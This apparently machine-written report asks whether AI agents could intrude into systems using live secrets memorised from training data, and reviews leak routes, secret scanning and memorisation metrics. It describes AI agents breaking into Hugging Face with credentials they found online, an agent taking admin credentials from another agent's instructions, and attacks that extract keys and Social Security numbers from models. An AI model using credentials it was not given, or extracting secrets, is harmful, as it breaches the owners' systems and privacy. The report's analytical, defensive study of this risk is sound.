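# Leaked Secrets in AI Training Data and Their Use in Autonomous Intrusion

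## Leaked secrets, language models and the claim to be tested

Language models learn from very large collections of text and code, much of it copied from the public web. Some of that text contains passwords, keys and other strings that give access to accounts and computer systems, because people publish them by mistake or thieves post what they have stolen. A model can memorize pieces of its training text well enough to reproduce them. These facts suggest that an AI agent might break into a system with a password or key it learned in training, without having to find one first.

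The published evidence supports parts of this claim but does not prove the whole. Developers train models on web text that contains working secrets. Models have output genuine keys, mixed with many invented ones. AI agents have also broken into real systems with other people's credentials. But in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the agents found those credentials online, according to OpenAI, which investigated its own models' part in the intrusion. No public evidence yet shows an agent getting into a system with a secret it learned in training.

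### Terms

A secret is a string of characters that grants access to a system. The system checks the string and not the person presenting it, so anyone with a copy can get in. The most familiar kind is the password, which a person usually chooses and types next to a username. Programs use API keys in a similar way. An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software connect to another, and NIST's *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025) treats APIs as a standard part of business computing. According to IBM's *What is an API key?*, the key lets the owner of a service check that the program calling it has permission. Machines generate most API keys, so they tend to be long and random rather than short and guessable like passwords. This difference strongly affects what a model is likely to retain.

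A secret, such as a password, may be useless to someone who does not know which account it opens. A credential is a secret together with the account or service it opens, and a live secret is one that the service still accepts.

Many stolen passwords circulate in breach dumps, which are files of account data taken from a service and then published or traded. Criminals recombine them. Hunt's *2 billion email addresses were exposed* distinguishes the logs that malware collects on infected machines from the lists that attackers use for credential stuffing (trying stolen username and password pairs on other sites), which usually originate in earlier breaches. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their email address appears in such data, notes that text pastes of account data often appear online briefly and then vanish.

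A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from a large body of text and code called the pretraining corpus. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. An autonomous intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system in which an agent chooses and carries out the steps without a person directing each one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) similarly described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

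### Recall, search and guess

An agent that was not given a credential can still obtain one through recall, search or guessing. Recall means producing the secret from the agent's weights, search means finding it in files, on the web or elsewhere in the agent's surroundings, and guessing means trying likely values until one works.

All three can look alike from outside, since the target system's log shows only a successful login. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, faced the same difficulty in hacking tests, where an agent proves that it has solved a challenge by submitting a hidden string called a flag. They traced the source of the flags in 1,435 attempts by six models. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the agent had worked out 115 of these, recalled nine from training, guessed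 one, and picked up one from the context of the run. They could not settle the remaining case. A simple detector that looked only at the command producing the flag was almost useless, raising the alarm on 28.2 percent of the flags that a demonstrated attack supported and 29.0 percent of those without such support. The nine recalled flags are weak evidence of how often agents recall real keys, because the challenges came from established benchmarks and a practice flag is not a credential for a live service. They do show that a claim of recall requires the full record of what the agent saw and did before the string appeared.

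Secrets in a model's weights are also distinct from secrets in its context, which is the text available to the model during a session, including the user's request, the developer's instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. A secret can be in the context without the model having memorised it. In a collection of chatbot conversations about code, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) identified 111 that contained actual API secrets. Users had supplied the secrets in 84 of these, which contained 34 distinct keys, some still in use. Secrets can also come from software. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes credentials that reach an agent through written instructions, the settings of the machine it runs on, and text that a program prints.

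Secrets in a model's context are a security problem, but leaking them is not evidence that the model retained anything from its pretraining corpus. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless-looking outputs carry some information about it. An adversary trained to exploit this extracted full Social Security numbers from agents running on two leading models. An agent that reads another agent's context is also searching rather than recalling. In an experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the attacking agent opened the defending agent's instructions on a machine they shared and found administrator credentials there.

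### The six conditions

The claim that leaked training data makes agents dangerous intruders runs several propositions together. Set out separately, they are:

1. Live secrets are in the training data.
2. The model retains them.
3. The model can produce them without burying them in invented ones.
4. They still work, on a target that the agent can identify.
5. An agent will use them.
6. Recall gives an intruder something that search, theft and guessing do not.

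For a break-in by recall, conditions 1 to 5 must all hold for the same secret. It is not enough that some secrets in the corpus are live, that a model has memorised others, and that agents have used still others that they found on a website. Condition 6 is needed to show that the training data added to the danger. An agent could break in with a recalled password that also appears in a public manual, but the training data would then have added nothing to the danger.

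Evidence for the first condition on the list is easily mistaken for evidence for the last. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reported 12,000 live secrets in a single archive of web pages. The finding was then added to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, as *Incident 956*. The entry names Copilot, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT among the allegedly implicated systems, but the harms it describes are all things that someone could have done with the secrets. The scan bears on condition 1 but does not show whether any of those models retained a key.

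Retention would not help an intruder much either if the model could not output the keys reliably, and models are good at inventing strings that look right. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models further on code containing known keys and then tried to recover the keys. On average, between about 2 and 24 percent of the plausible candidates their method produced were genuine, depending on the service the keys were for. At the low end, an intruder would have to try about forty keys to find a genuine one, and the service could notice each failed attempt. The conditions also favoured retention, because the models had just been trained on a small set made up of such keys.

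The same researchers recovered a handful of keys from three deployed models, including OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They found public matches for the keys on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and for ethical reasons did not test whether any still worked. The keys therefore count towards conditions 2 and 3 but leave condition 4 open. The matches also complicate condition 6, because they are evidence both that the models did not invent the keys and that an intruder could have found them by searching GitHub.

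A model's recall would have an advantage over web search when the public copy of a secret is gone. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, argued early on that an owner can delete information from a web page but not from a model that has already trained on it. A paste that is no longer online would be an example if the corpus captured it in time, the model retained the password in it, and the owner never changed that password. The claim of a new danger rests mostly on such cases, which are a much narrower class than "secrets in the training data". Recall might also be more convenient, since an agent cut off from the internet could use it when it cannot search the web, though the agent would still need a connection to the system that the secret opens.

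### Three hard examples

A company's documentation often includes a dummy key to show programmers where the real one goes. Programmers copy the sample code into project after project, and models memorise repeated text best. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that models seldom memorise rarely duplicated samples and that memorisation climbs faster than the number of copies. A model may therefore reproduce the dummy key perfectly, even though it never gave access to anything. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, allowed for this when they prompted an open code model to fill in missing keys. They counted an output as real if the service accepted it or, failing that, if it appeared on GitHub and was not a usage example. A key they counted as real may still not work, since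 it could qualify on the GitHub search alone.

A factory-default password fails condition 6 instead. Suppose a manufacturer ships every router of one model with the same password and prints it in the manual. Many owners never change it, so it often works. The manual is online and people quote it in forums, so a model could easily have memorised the password along with the name of the device. An agent that typed it in might satisfy conditions 1 to 5. It would still fail condition 6, because anyone who wants the password can already find it, and any list of common defaults would work as well. The example also shows how recall can overlap with guessing. The agent draws the password from its weights, but tries it because so many devices accept it. Counting such logins as uses of leaked training data would overstate the danger.

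If a programmer publishes a long, random, working API key only once, on one page, and that page enters the corpus, it is doubtful that a model will retain the key. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this kind of memorisation and concluded that, with the usual size of training batch, models with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary string word for word from a single exposure. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cited here as *Position* (2026), attributes many apparent exceptions to models rebuilding templated text or frequent patterns. A model cannot rebuild a random key this way because the key follows no template.

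It is less certain how far this applies to the largest models. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted chosen texts into training data at controlled rates and found that a model with 8 billion parameters memorised them after fewer repetitions than one with 1 billion. They also found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a model retains a password seen once in a small corpus better than the same password seen once in a large one. Leading developers have increased the size of both model and corpus, which have opposite effects on memorisation. A key leaked once is probably not retained, but the experiments do not rule it out.

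The examples show a tension between conditions 2 and 6. When there are more copies of a secret, a model is more likely to retain it, but anyone with a search tool can also find it more easily. Recall would be most valuable for rare, hard-to-find keys, which a model is least likely to have retained.

### Where each remedy acts

Scrubbing means deleting or replacing secrets in the data before training. It targets conditions 1 and 2, since a model cannot retain a key that was not in its training data. It depends on recognising the secrets, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, calls detection and masking a first line of defence that may miss secrets in unfamiliar formats. Scrubbing also leaves the original web page unchanged, so an agent could still find the secret by searching.

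Revocation targets condition 4. When the issuing service cancels a key, every copy stops working at once, whether it is in a model, on a web page or in a thief's files. The difficulty is finding someone to revoke the key. Leon judged it impractical to explain the problem to some 12,000 website owners and instead contacted the companies whose users were most affected, which cancelled several thousand keys.

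Refusal training targets condition 5 by teaching a model to decline to use credentials it was not given. In principle it covers found or guessed passwords as well as recalled ones, but it protects only against models that have had the training and still follow it. It can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its own systems with commercial models, the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests, and it had to use an open-weight model on its own machines.

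## How live secrets get into training data, and how many there are

Condition 1, that live secrets are in the training data, is the easiest of the six to check. Some developers publish their pretraining corpora, and security companies have searched several of the largest for working keys. Most of the keys got there by accident. Someone left a secret in a public place, a crawler (a program that copies web pages or files in bulk) picked it up, and the people building a dataset used the crawler's copy.

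### Routes into the corpus

A web page often needs another company's service, for example to add a visitor's address to a mailing list. The website's own server can safely hold the service's key and send the request, but some developers write the key into the page instead. The page doesn't display the key, but anyone who opens the source code can read it, and so can a crawler. Leon found nearly 1,500 different keys for the email marketing service Mailchimp exposed this way. On one page, a live-chat feature contained 17 working Slack webhooks, which are web addresses that let anyone who has them post to a company's chat channels.

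A developer can also publish a key without typing it into the page. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined about 10 million popular websites as a browser would load them and confirmed 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. They found 84 percent of the exposures in JavaScript, the code a browser runs when it opens a page. Of these, 62 percent were in bundles, which build software assembles from many smaller files before a site goes live. If that software copies a key from the developer's private settings into the bundle, a check of the original code will not find it.

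Public code repositories supply far more secrets than web pages do. A repository holds a project's files and a history of saved changes, called commits. Programmers sometimes type a real key into a file while testing and then publish the file with the project. If they delete the key later, it stays in the history. Some overwritten code also survives outside the copy of a repository that most scanners examine, so those scanners miss almost 18 percent of secrets, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Aqua Security finds significant exposure of enterprise secrets*.

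When a dataset includes only current files, secrets that remain only in a repository's history don't reach the model, though a thief can still find them there. The Stack v3, a collection of public GitHub code assembled for training language models, is one such dataset. According to Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), it contains each repository's default branch (the main version of the project) as it stood when the crawler visited. It therefore still includes keys deleted after that visit but not keys deleted before it, which may appear in older datasets.

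AI coding tools have added to the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) compared public commits that credited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with public commits in general. In 2025, a secret appeared in 3.2 percent of the Claude Code commits, against 1.5 percent overall, although the two rates were about equal by December. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Some official setup guides had shown users how to put their keys directly in these files.

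Breach data can enter training data when a crawler copies a text paste before it disappears. None of the scans described below measures how much of this material reaches training data. They look mainly for machine-issued keys, and a researcher would have to log in to a stranger's account to test a stolen email password.

Users also paste secrets into chatbots, usually inside code they want help with, and researchers have published large collections of chatbot conversations. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* traces one such leak. A user pasted a key for Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains, into a single ChatGPT conversation. That conversation was included in WildChat, a public chat collection, and the key spread from there to 1,131 public datasets. A working key for a Brazilian lending company's Amazon cloud account leaked the same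 way through another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which others had copied about 18 times.

The newest route is through published logs of coding agents' work. Developers share these logs so that others can study or reproduce a session, and an agent that handles a key may leave it in the log. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, collected 6,708 agent logs from GitHub and Hugging Face and counted the private items in the models' hidden reasoning. They found 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys in sessions by real users, excluding benchmark runs. A language model labelled the items, so the counts may include items that were not live secrets.

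A model trained on such logs as ordinary text could not read the hidden part, which is encrypted, but it could read the visible part. Panfilov and colleagues found 704 private items of all kinds in real users' sessions, and only 64 were completely absent from the visible chat. These items include names and postal addresses, so the visible share could be higher or lower for secrets alone, but it is unlikely to be small.

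Agents can also publish secrets. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reported that 101 agents had posted 572 strings formatted like API keys. Because these strings were identified by pattern matching, some may be example keys or made up.

### How secret scanning works

Whether a string is a secret depends on what it gives access to, which the text alone does not show. Scanning software therefore has to rely on indirect signs, each of which is unreliable for a different reason.

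Many services issue keys in a fixed format, so scanners can search for matching text. The share of matches that are working keys depends heavily on how unusual the format is. When Demir and colleagues used TruffleHog, Truffle Security's open-source scanner, it flagged 219 strings as keys for the messaging service Telegram, and 186 of them worked. The pattern for GitHub keys was much looser and also matched session identifiers, file fingerprints and other harmless strings common on web pages. That pattern flagged 1.9 million strings, of which 119 worked.

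Pattern matching gives fewer false alarms in code, but false alarms still outnumber real secrets. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SecretBench, a public test set whose makers ran 761 patterns over 818 GitHub repositories and found 97,479 candidates. Reviewers read each candidate with its surrounding code and judged 15,084 of them, about 15 percent, to be genuine.

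Pattern matching also misses some secrets. A scanner cannot match a format that nobody has described to it, and passwords follow no set format. It may also overlook a key that a developer has encoded or split into pieces. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* adds that scanners designed for code do not cover secrets in plain-language instructions or in the text that programs print.

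A scanner can instead look for randomness, since machine-made keys tend to be more random than words or ordinary code. A common measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the proportion of the string made up by the i-th character. One letter repeated 16 times scores 0 bits. Any 16 different characters score 4 bits, even the first 16 letters of the alphabet in order, because the formula depends only on how often each character occurs. File fingerprints and encoded images also score high. A password made from a pet's name and a year scores low, so this method tends to miss secrets that people choose themselves.

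Scanner developers try to reduce the errors by using context, such as the name of the variable that holds the string. GitGuardian adds a machine-learning filter that removes likely false alarms, and accepts that it will sometimes discard a real secret. Some cases remain uncertain after filtering. *WildCode Revisited* reports that manual inspection of 209 candidate conversations confirmed real secrets in just over half.

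The most reliable test is to try the key on the service that issued it. The scanner sends a harmless request, such as one for the account name, and records whether the service accepts the key. This eliminates nearly all false alarms, but someone has to write a separate checker for every service. Demir and colleagues found strings of 557 credential types but verified only those for 14 services. In its customers' systems, GitGuardian counted 1.3 million secrets that it had no way to validate, and rated 17,000 of them critical.

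Some secrets, such as private keys, have no issuer who can confirm whether they still work. A private key is a long number that its owner generates, for example to prove a website's identity. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public records of website certificates and could match 4.5 percent of them to a trusted certificate. The other keys may be used for something else or not used at all.

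Even a key that works may not need protecting. Google issues keys for its Maps service that are meant to appear in web pages. Truffle Security points out that they have the same format as keys for Google's Gemini models, whose use is billed to the owner, so pattern matching cannot distinguish the two. A scan limited to live secrets therefore includes some keys that were never confidential, and it also leaves out many real secrets that it cannot check.

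### The Common Crawl scan

Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages and one of the most widely used sources of text for training language models. Leon ran TruffleHog over its December 2024 edition, which contained 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages. He found 11,908 live secrets of 219 types.

These live secrets appeared on 2.76 million pages, about a thousandth of the pages searched.

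Some live secrets are copied far more than others. Of the live secrets, 63 percent appeared on more than one page, and a single key for Walk Score, which rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Leon noticed that some software firms use one key on all their clients' sites. Demir and colleagues traced another 3,752 exposures to one company's script, which carried the same credential to the many websites that loaded it. Since models memorise repeated strings more readily, the Walk Score key is much more likely to be memorised than the 37 percent of secrets that appeared on only one page, though it would be of little use to an intruder.

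Demir and colleagues make two criticisms of Leon's scan. One is that it covers only what a server sends when a crawler first requests a page, so it misses keys in material that a browser loads afterwards. In their own data, only about 5 percent of exposures were in the initial page. This is a serious gap in a survey of leaks on the web, but it matters less for training data, because a key that the crawler never stored cannot reach a model through Common Crawl. The static archive is therefore the right thing to search, even though searching it underestimates what an agent with a browser could find.

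Their other criticism is stronger. The scan does not separate sensitive keys from those that are safe to publish, so probably fewer than 11,908 would help an intruder, though some certainly would. Leon notes that an attacker could use the Mailchimp keys to send phishing messages or steal customer data.

The scan also does not show which data any particular model learned from. Developers seldom train on a raw crawl. They remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and some also mask personal data and secrets. This filtering may remove a page that contains a key, but a developer who combines several editions of the archive may pick up keys that were not in the December one. Leon had no access to proprietary datasets and did not search DeepSeek's own corpus. His title refers to "DeepSeek's Training Data" because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trains on Common Crawl.

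Leon's main worry was insecure coding advice rather than intrusion. He had noticed that language models often suggest writing keys directly into code, and he suspected that they had learned this from the many examples in their training data. A model learns the bad practice equally well from working, dead and dummy keys.

### Scans of code

Researchers measured leaked secrets on GitHub well before anyone connected the leaks with language models. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that Meli and colleagues (2019) found secrets on a large scale in public repositories, many of which stayed valid long after programmers had committed them. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) recount in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* that Feng and colleagues (2022) looked for passwords, which key scanners tend to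 miss, and found more than 142,000 in about 64,000 repositories.

GitGuardian, which continuously monitors public GitHub commits, detected 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. It found at least one secret in 5.6 percent of the public repositories it monitored and in 32.2 percent of companies' internal repositories, so the public web holds only some of the secrets that have leaked into code.

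The 34 percent increase depends on a revised count for 2024. GitGuardian had earlier reported 23.8 million secrets for that year, and a rise from that figure to 28.65 million would be only about 20 percent. Before publishing the new report, the company reprocessed its data back to 2021 with a better filter for false alarms, which cut the 2024 count by roughly a tenth, to about 21 million. Most of the remaining detections have not been confirmed as live by a service.

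Since February 2024, GitHub has by default blocked programmers from publishing code that contains a secret it recognises, though they can override the block. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halved the rate at which recognised secrets reach public code. The default list covers more than 200 types of key but leaves out many other secrets, including the connection strings that programs use to log in to databases, because their formats are too general to block without also blocking harmless code.

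That estimate comes from the largest published count of live secrets in a dataset made for training. Truffle Security searched The Stack v3, which covers some 58 billion files from 224 million repositories and was crawled until August 2025. In July 2026 the company tested the credentials it had found with the services that issued them, and 543,699 different ones still worked. GitHub's default block would not have recognised 51.8 percent of these. There is some overlap between that group and the 199,843 (36.8 percent) that were in files last changed after the block took effect.

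Truffle Security also argues that leaks are becoming more frequent. It found 3.72 live credentials per million files last changed in 2014, and 11.62 per million for 2025. However, newer files would contain more live keys even if programmers had leaked them at a constant rate. A key from 2014 has had more than a decade in which its owner could cancel it or its service could close, while a key from 2025 has had about a year.

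Truffle Security searched *stack-v3-full*, the raw version of The Stack v3. According to its description, the files are as they were on GitHub and may contain credentials and API keys. For those who only want to train a model, the publishers recommend a separate version, *stack-v3-train*, from which they have removed duplicates, low-quality files and personal data. The figure of 543,699 therefore applies to the data before filtering and does not show how many live secrets remain afterward.

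Ayrey, also of Truffle Security, scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, where developers share much of the open training data. The scan covered 7.6 petabytes in roughly 815,000 datasets and finished without errors on about 670,000 of them. It found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets, including some of the most important ones. The original Stack and copies derived from it held 51,571 live keys, and the Dolma family, a series of corpora from the Allen Institute for AI, held 28,110.

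Dataset builders start from other people's datasets, so a key in a popular collection gets copied into the datasets made from it. Ayrey found 44 percent of the keys in more than one dataset, and 19,380 in ten or more. Nearly all of the most widely copied keys had passed through one of the big collections of scraped code or web text. The 221,303 credentials on Hugging Face and the 543,699 in The Stack v3 cannot be added together, because both scans include code from GitHub and the same key may be in both.

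Truffle Security and GitGuardian both sell secret-scanning products and benefit from alarming totals. The live counts are harder to inflate than the others, because a service either accepts a key or rejects it. Leon, Ayrey, and Demir and colleagues all relied on TruffleHog, so their three counts omit any type of secret it cannot recognise.

### Open and closed corpora

Open corpora meet condition 1. The Allen Institute trains its OLMo models on Dolma and publishes both, so outsiders can search the same data the models learned from. Ayrey found live keys in the Dolma family, including Dolma 3, a later release. He did not test whether any model had retained them.

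Filtering reduces the number of secrets but does not eliminate them. Rabin and colleagues compared the code in two earlier releases of Dolma, which the Allen Institute had used to train versions of OLMo. For the later release, the institute switched to code that another project had already cleaned of much of its personal data and many of its secret keys. The later release had slightly more code but 65 percent fewer snippets containing what looked like secret keys. The researchers identified the keys by pattern and inspected a sample by hand, but did not ask the issuers whether the keys worked. Their result is good evidence that the choice of source and filter matters, but weaker evidence of how many live secrets remained.

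Much less is known about the corpora behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers keep them private. Those developers have access to the same public web pages and repositories as everyone else, so their raw data very probably contains live secrets. Outsiders cannot see how much of this public material the companies use, how well their filters catch unusual formats and ordinary passwords, or whether they add private sources, such as users' conversations, that no public scan has covered. Filtering is unlikely to have removed every live secret from corpora this large, but no published count confirms that some remain.

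## What it means for a model to have memorised a secret

A model can recall a live key from its pretraining corpus only if it retained the key. Researchers measure retention in several ways, which can give different results for the same string. For example, a model may assign a key a higher probability than every alternative and still almost never output it.

### Why training stores some strings whole

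In pretraining, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more likely. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token, so the penalty is zero only when the model assigns probability 1 to the exact token in the corpus.

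A model can reduce its penalty on most text by learning general patterns such as grammar, which apply to millions of sentences. A random key has no pattern beyond its length and character set, so once the model has learned those, it can predict the key better only by storing information about that particular key. Enough such adjustments to the model's weights can store the whole key, even though nobody intended it.

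A model can memorise a secret before it has been trained for too long. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on financial news with an added sentence containing a random nine-digit number. Memorisation of the number rose while the network was still getting better at predicting unseen text, and stopped rising once further training made those predictions worse.

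A random key is also a clear test of memorisation. Suppose a key has 32 characters, each drawn at random from the 62 letters and digits. Each character carries log₂ 62 ≈ 5.95 bits, so the key carries about 190 bits, and a single guess has about one chance in 2 × 10⁵⁷ of being right. If a model outputs the correct key when the key is nowhere in its context, a lucky guess is too unlikely to explain it. An ordinary sentence or a common password is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a good predictor might produce either without having stored it.

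Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used the same reasoning to measure how much a model can hold. They trained models only on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 190-bit key needs the capacity of about 53 parameters. Truffle Security found 543,699 live credentials in The Stack v3. If each were 190 bits long and the same rate held for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is well beyond the sizes tested, all of them would fit in less than half a percent of the model's capacity.

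A model therefore has enough capacity to memorise leaked keys, but they share that capacity with the rest of the corpus. Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceed a model's capacity, it stores less about individual examples and more about general patterns. A key that appears once among trillions of tokens influences very few of the adjustments to the model's weights during training, and later adjustments can undo its effect.

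### Exposure

*The Secret Sharer* introduced a measure called exposure. To compute it, researchers plant a canary, a made-up secret, in the training data, so they know its exact text and how often it appears. After training, they rank every value the canary could have had from most to least probable according to the model. Exposure is log₂ N − log₂ r, where N is the number of possible values and r is the canary's rank.

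A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so if the planted one ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 10⁹ − log₂ 1, or about 30 bits. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 20 bits. The median for numbers the model never saw is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone needs when working down the list from the top.

Exposure can detect retention too weak to show up in a model's output, so a high score does not mean that the model will output the secret. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the planted number ranked first out of a billion and was about 15 times as likely as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit. But choosing the most likely digit at each step would not have produced the planted number, because a different first digit was more likely.

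Scores are also hard to compare between kinds of secret. The researchers trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, some of which contained real social security and credit card numbers. They could extract a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32 bits but not a card number with an exposure of 36, because there are far more possible card numbers. (The estimates are extrapolations, so they can slightly exceed the true maximum, which is 30 for a social security number.)

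A long key has too many possible values to rank them all. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used reference codes with 2⁴³ possible values, so it compared each planted code with 19,999 random decoys instead. The highest possible score in this test is about 14 bits. For a 190-bit key, that score would be good evidence that the model retained something, but it would leave most of the key unaccounted for.

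### Extraction from the original context

Another test is whether the model outputs the string. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces exactly that string when prompted with the k tokens that preceded it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which means taking the most likely token at every step.

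Some passages are so predictable that a model can complete them without having trained on them. To allow for this, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, an older model that was trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6 percent of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a similarly sized model that had trained on the passages completed 40 percent.

The definition suits a researcher who has the corpus, but it fits an intruder's situation poorly, because someone who knows the exact lines before a key has usually seen the page or file that contains both. The test can also miss leaks because it accepts only the expected continuation. For passages with 100 copies in the corpus, 15.8 percent of outputs matched the expected text, but 32.6 percent appeared somewhere in the training data. If a model output a different company's genuine key, the test would not count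 that key as memorised.

In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023), Yang, Zhao and colleagues count a training string as memorised if any prompt, not only its original context, makes the model output it. They collected 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, an open code model with 1.5 billion parameters, without giving it any text to continue. The outputs contained more than 40,000 different snippets copied from its training data.

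Morris and colleagues object to definitions of this kind because a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string. In the extreme case, the prompt already contains that string. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Yang and colleagues' result, because an empty prompt contains nothing to copy.

Morris and colleagues propose counting bits instead. They measure how much shorter a description of the string becomes with the trained model than with a reference model that captures only general patterns. Someone who knows the format of the 32-character key still needs 190 bits to specify it. If the trained model gives the key a probability of 2⁻²⁰, the description shrinks to 20 bits, so the model holds about 170 bits of information about the key. This method measures partial retention well but gives little indication of how an outsider without the key could extract it.

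### Repeated tries

Most deployed models choose each token partly at random, so a user who repeats a request can get a different answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability. If a model outputs a string with chance q on each independent try, it fails n times in a row with chance (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that the string appears at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

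If q is 1 percent, one try will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 100 tries and 95 percent after 300. A greedy test can easily record such a string as not memorised, and repeating the test does not help because greedy decoding gives the same answer every time.

Hayes and colleagues show how this happens with a 50-token passage. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens. It ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding picked the wrong one and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage.

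Of 10,000 emails in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent from the 2.8-billion-parameter version, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04 percent. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent.

More tries also give the model more chances to produce the right text by accident, so the researchers ran the same test on emails the model had never seen. Of the training emails, 4.4 percent had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3 percent of the unseen emails. Even a billion guesses would have practically no chance of producing a random key by accident.

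Greedy decoding can overstate the risk when there are only a few tries. If the standard is an even chance of seeing the text, the smaller Pythia model needed more than 17 tries to match its rate under greedy decoding.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) explains that q is the product of the chances for each token, so slight uncertainty about each token can make the whole key much less likely to come out. Suppose a 32-character key takes up 20 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90 percent, the whole key comes out about 12 percent of the time. At 50 percent per token, it comes out about once in a million tries and would look nearly impossible to extract. Its exposure would still be at least 170 bits out of 190, because no more than a million different keys can each have a one-in-a-million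 chance, so by that measure the key would look thoroughly memorised.

### What makes memorisation more likely

Repetition has the clearest effect on memorisation. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate text freely and counted how often training passages reappeared. A passage with ten copies in the corpus appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy, rather than the ten times expected if output were proportional to the number of copies. Passages with a single copy very rarely appeared. Doubling the number of training passes through the whole corpus had a similar effect, roughly tripling the output of training text.

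Larger models memorise more of the same training data. In Carlini and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points, in a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. But the choice of training data can matter more than size. OPT, a model from another family with 66 billion parameters, reproduced less of the test corpus than the smallest model in the main experiment, which had 125 million. OPT's developers had trained it on an overlapping corpus after removing duplicates.

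The effect of the surrounding context comes partly from how the model is tested. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33 percent of the passages in the same sample when prompted with 50 tokens of the original text, and 65 percent when prompted with 450 tokens. Its training was identical in both cases, so the shorter prompt failed to reveal much of what the model had retained.

Context also affects what a model memorises during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models, meaning they trained existing models further on a smaller dataset, to end each answer with a four-digit code. When the request already contained the code, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy it and retained almost nothing, with median exposure still below 1.2 bits after 64 repetitions. When the request left the code out, the model had to associate it with the rest of the text, and median exposure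 reached its maximum of 13.3 bits within 16 repetitions. If pretraining works similarly, a model may memorise a key less strongly from ten copies in one file than from one copy in each of ten files, because it can predict the later copies in a file from the first.

When a model sees a secret during training matters, because later training can erase what it memorised earlier. In *The Secret Sharer*, exposure rose sharply whenever the network trained on the planted number, then tended to fall gradually. Wei and colleagues inserted sensitive text at different stages of pretraining in six models with a billion parameters each, and found that the models could forget text they did not keep seeing.

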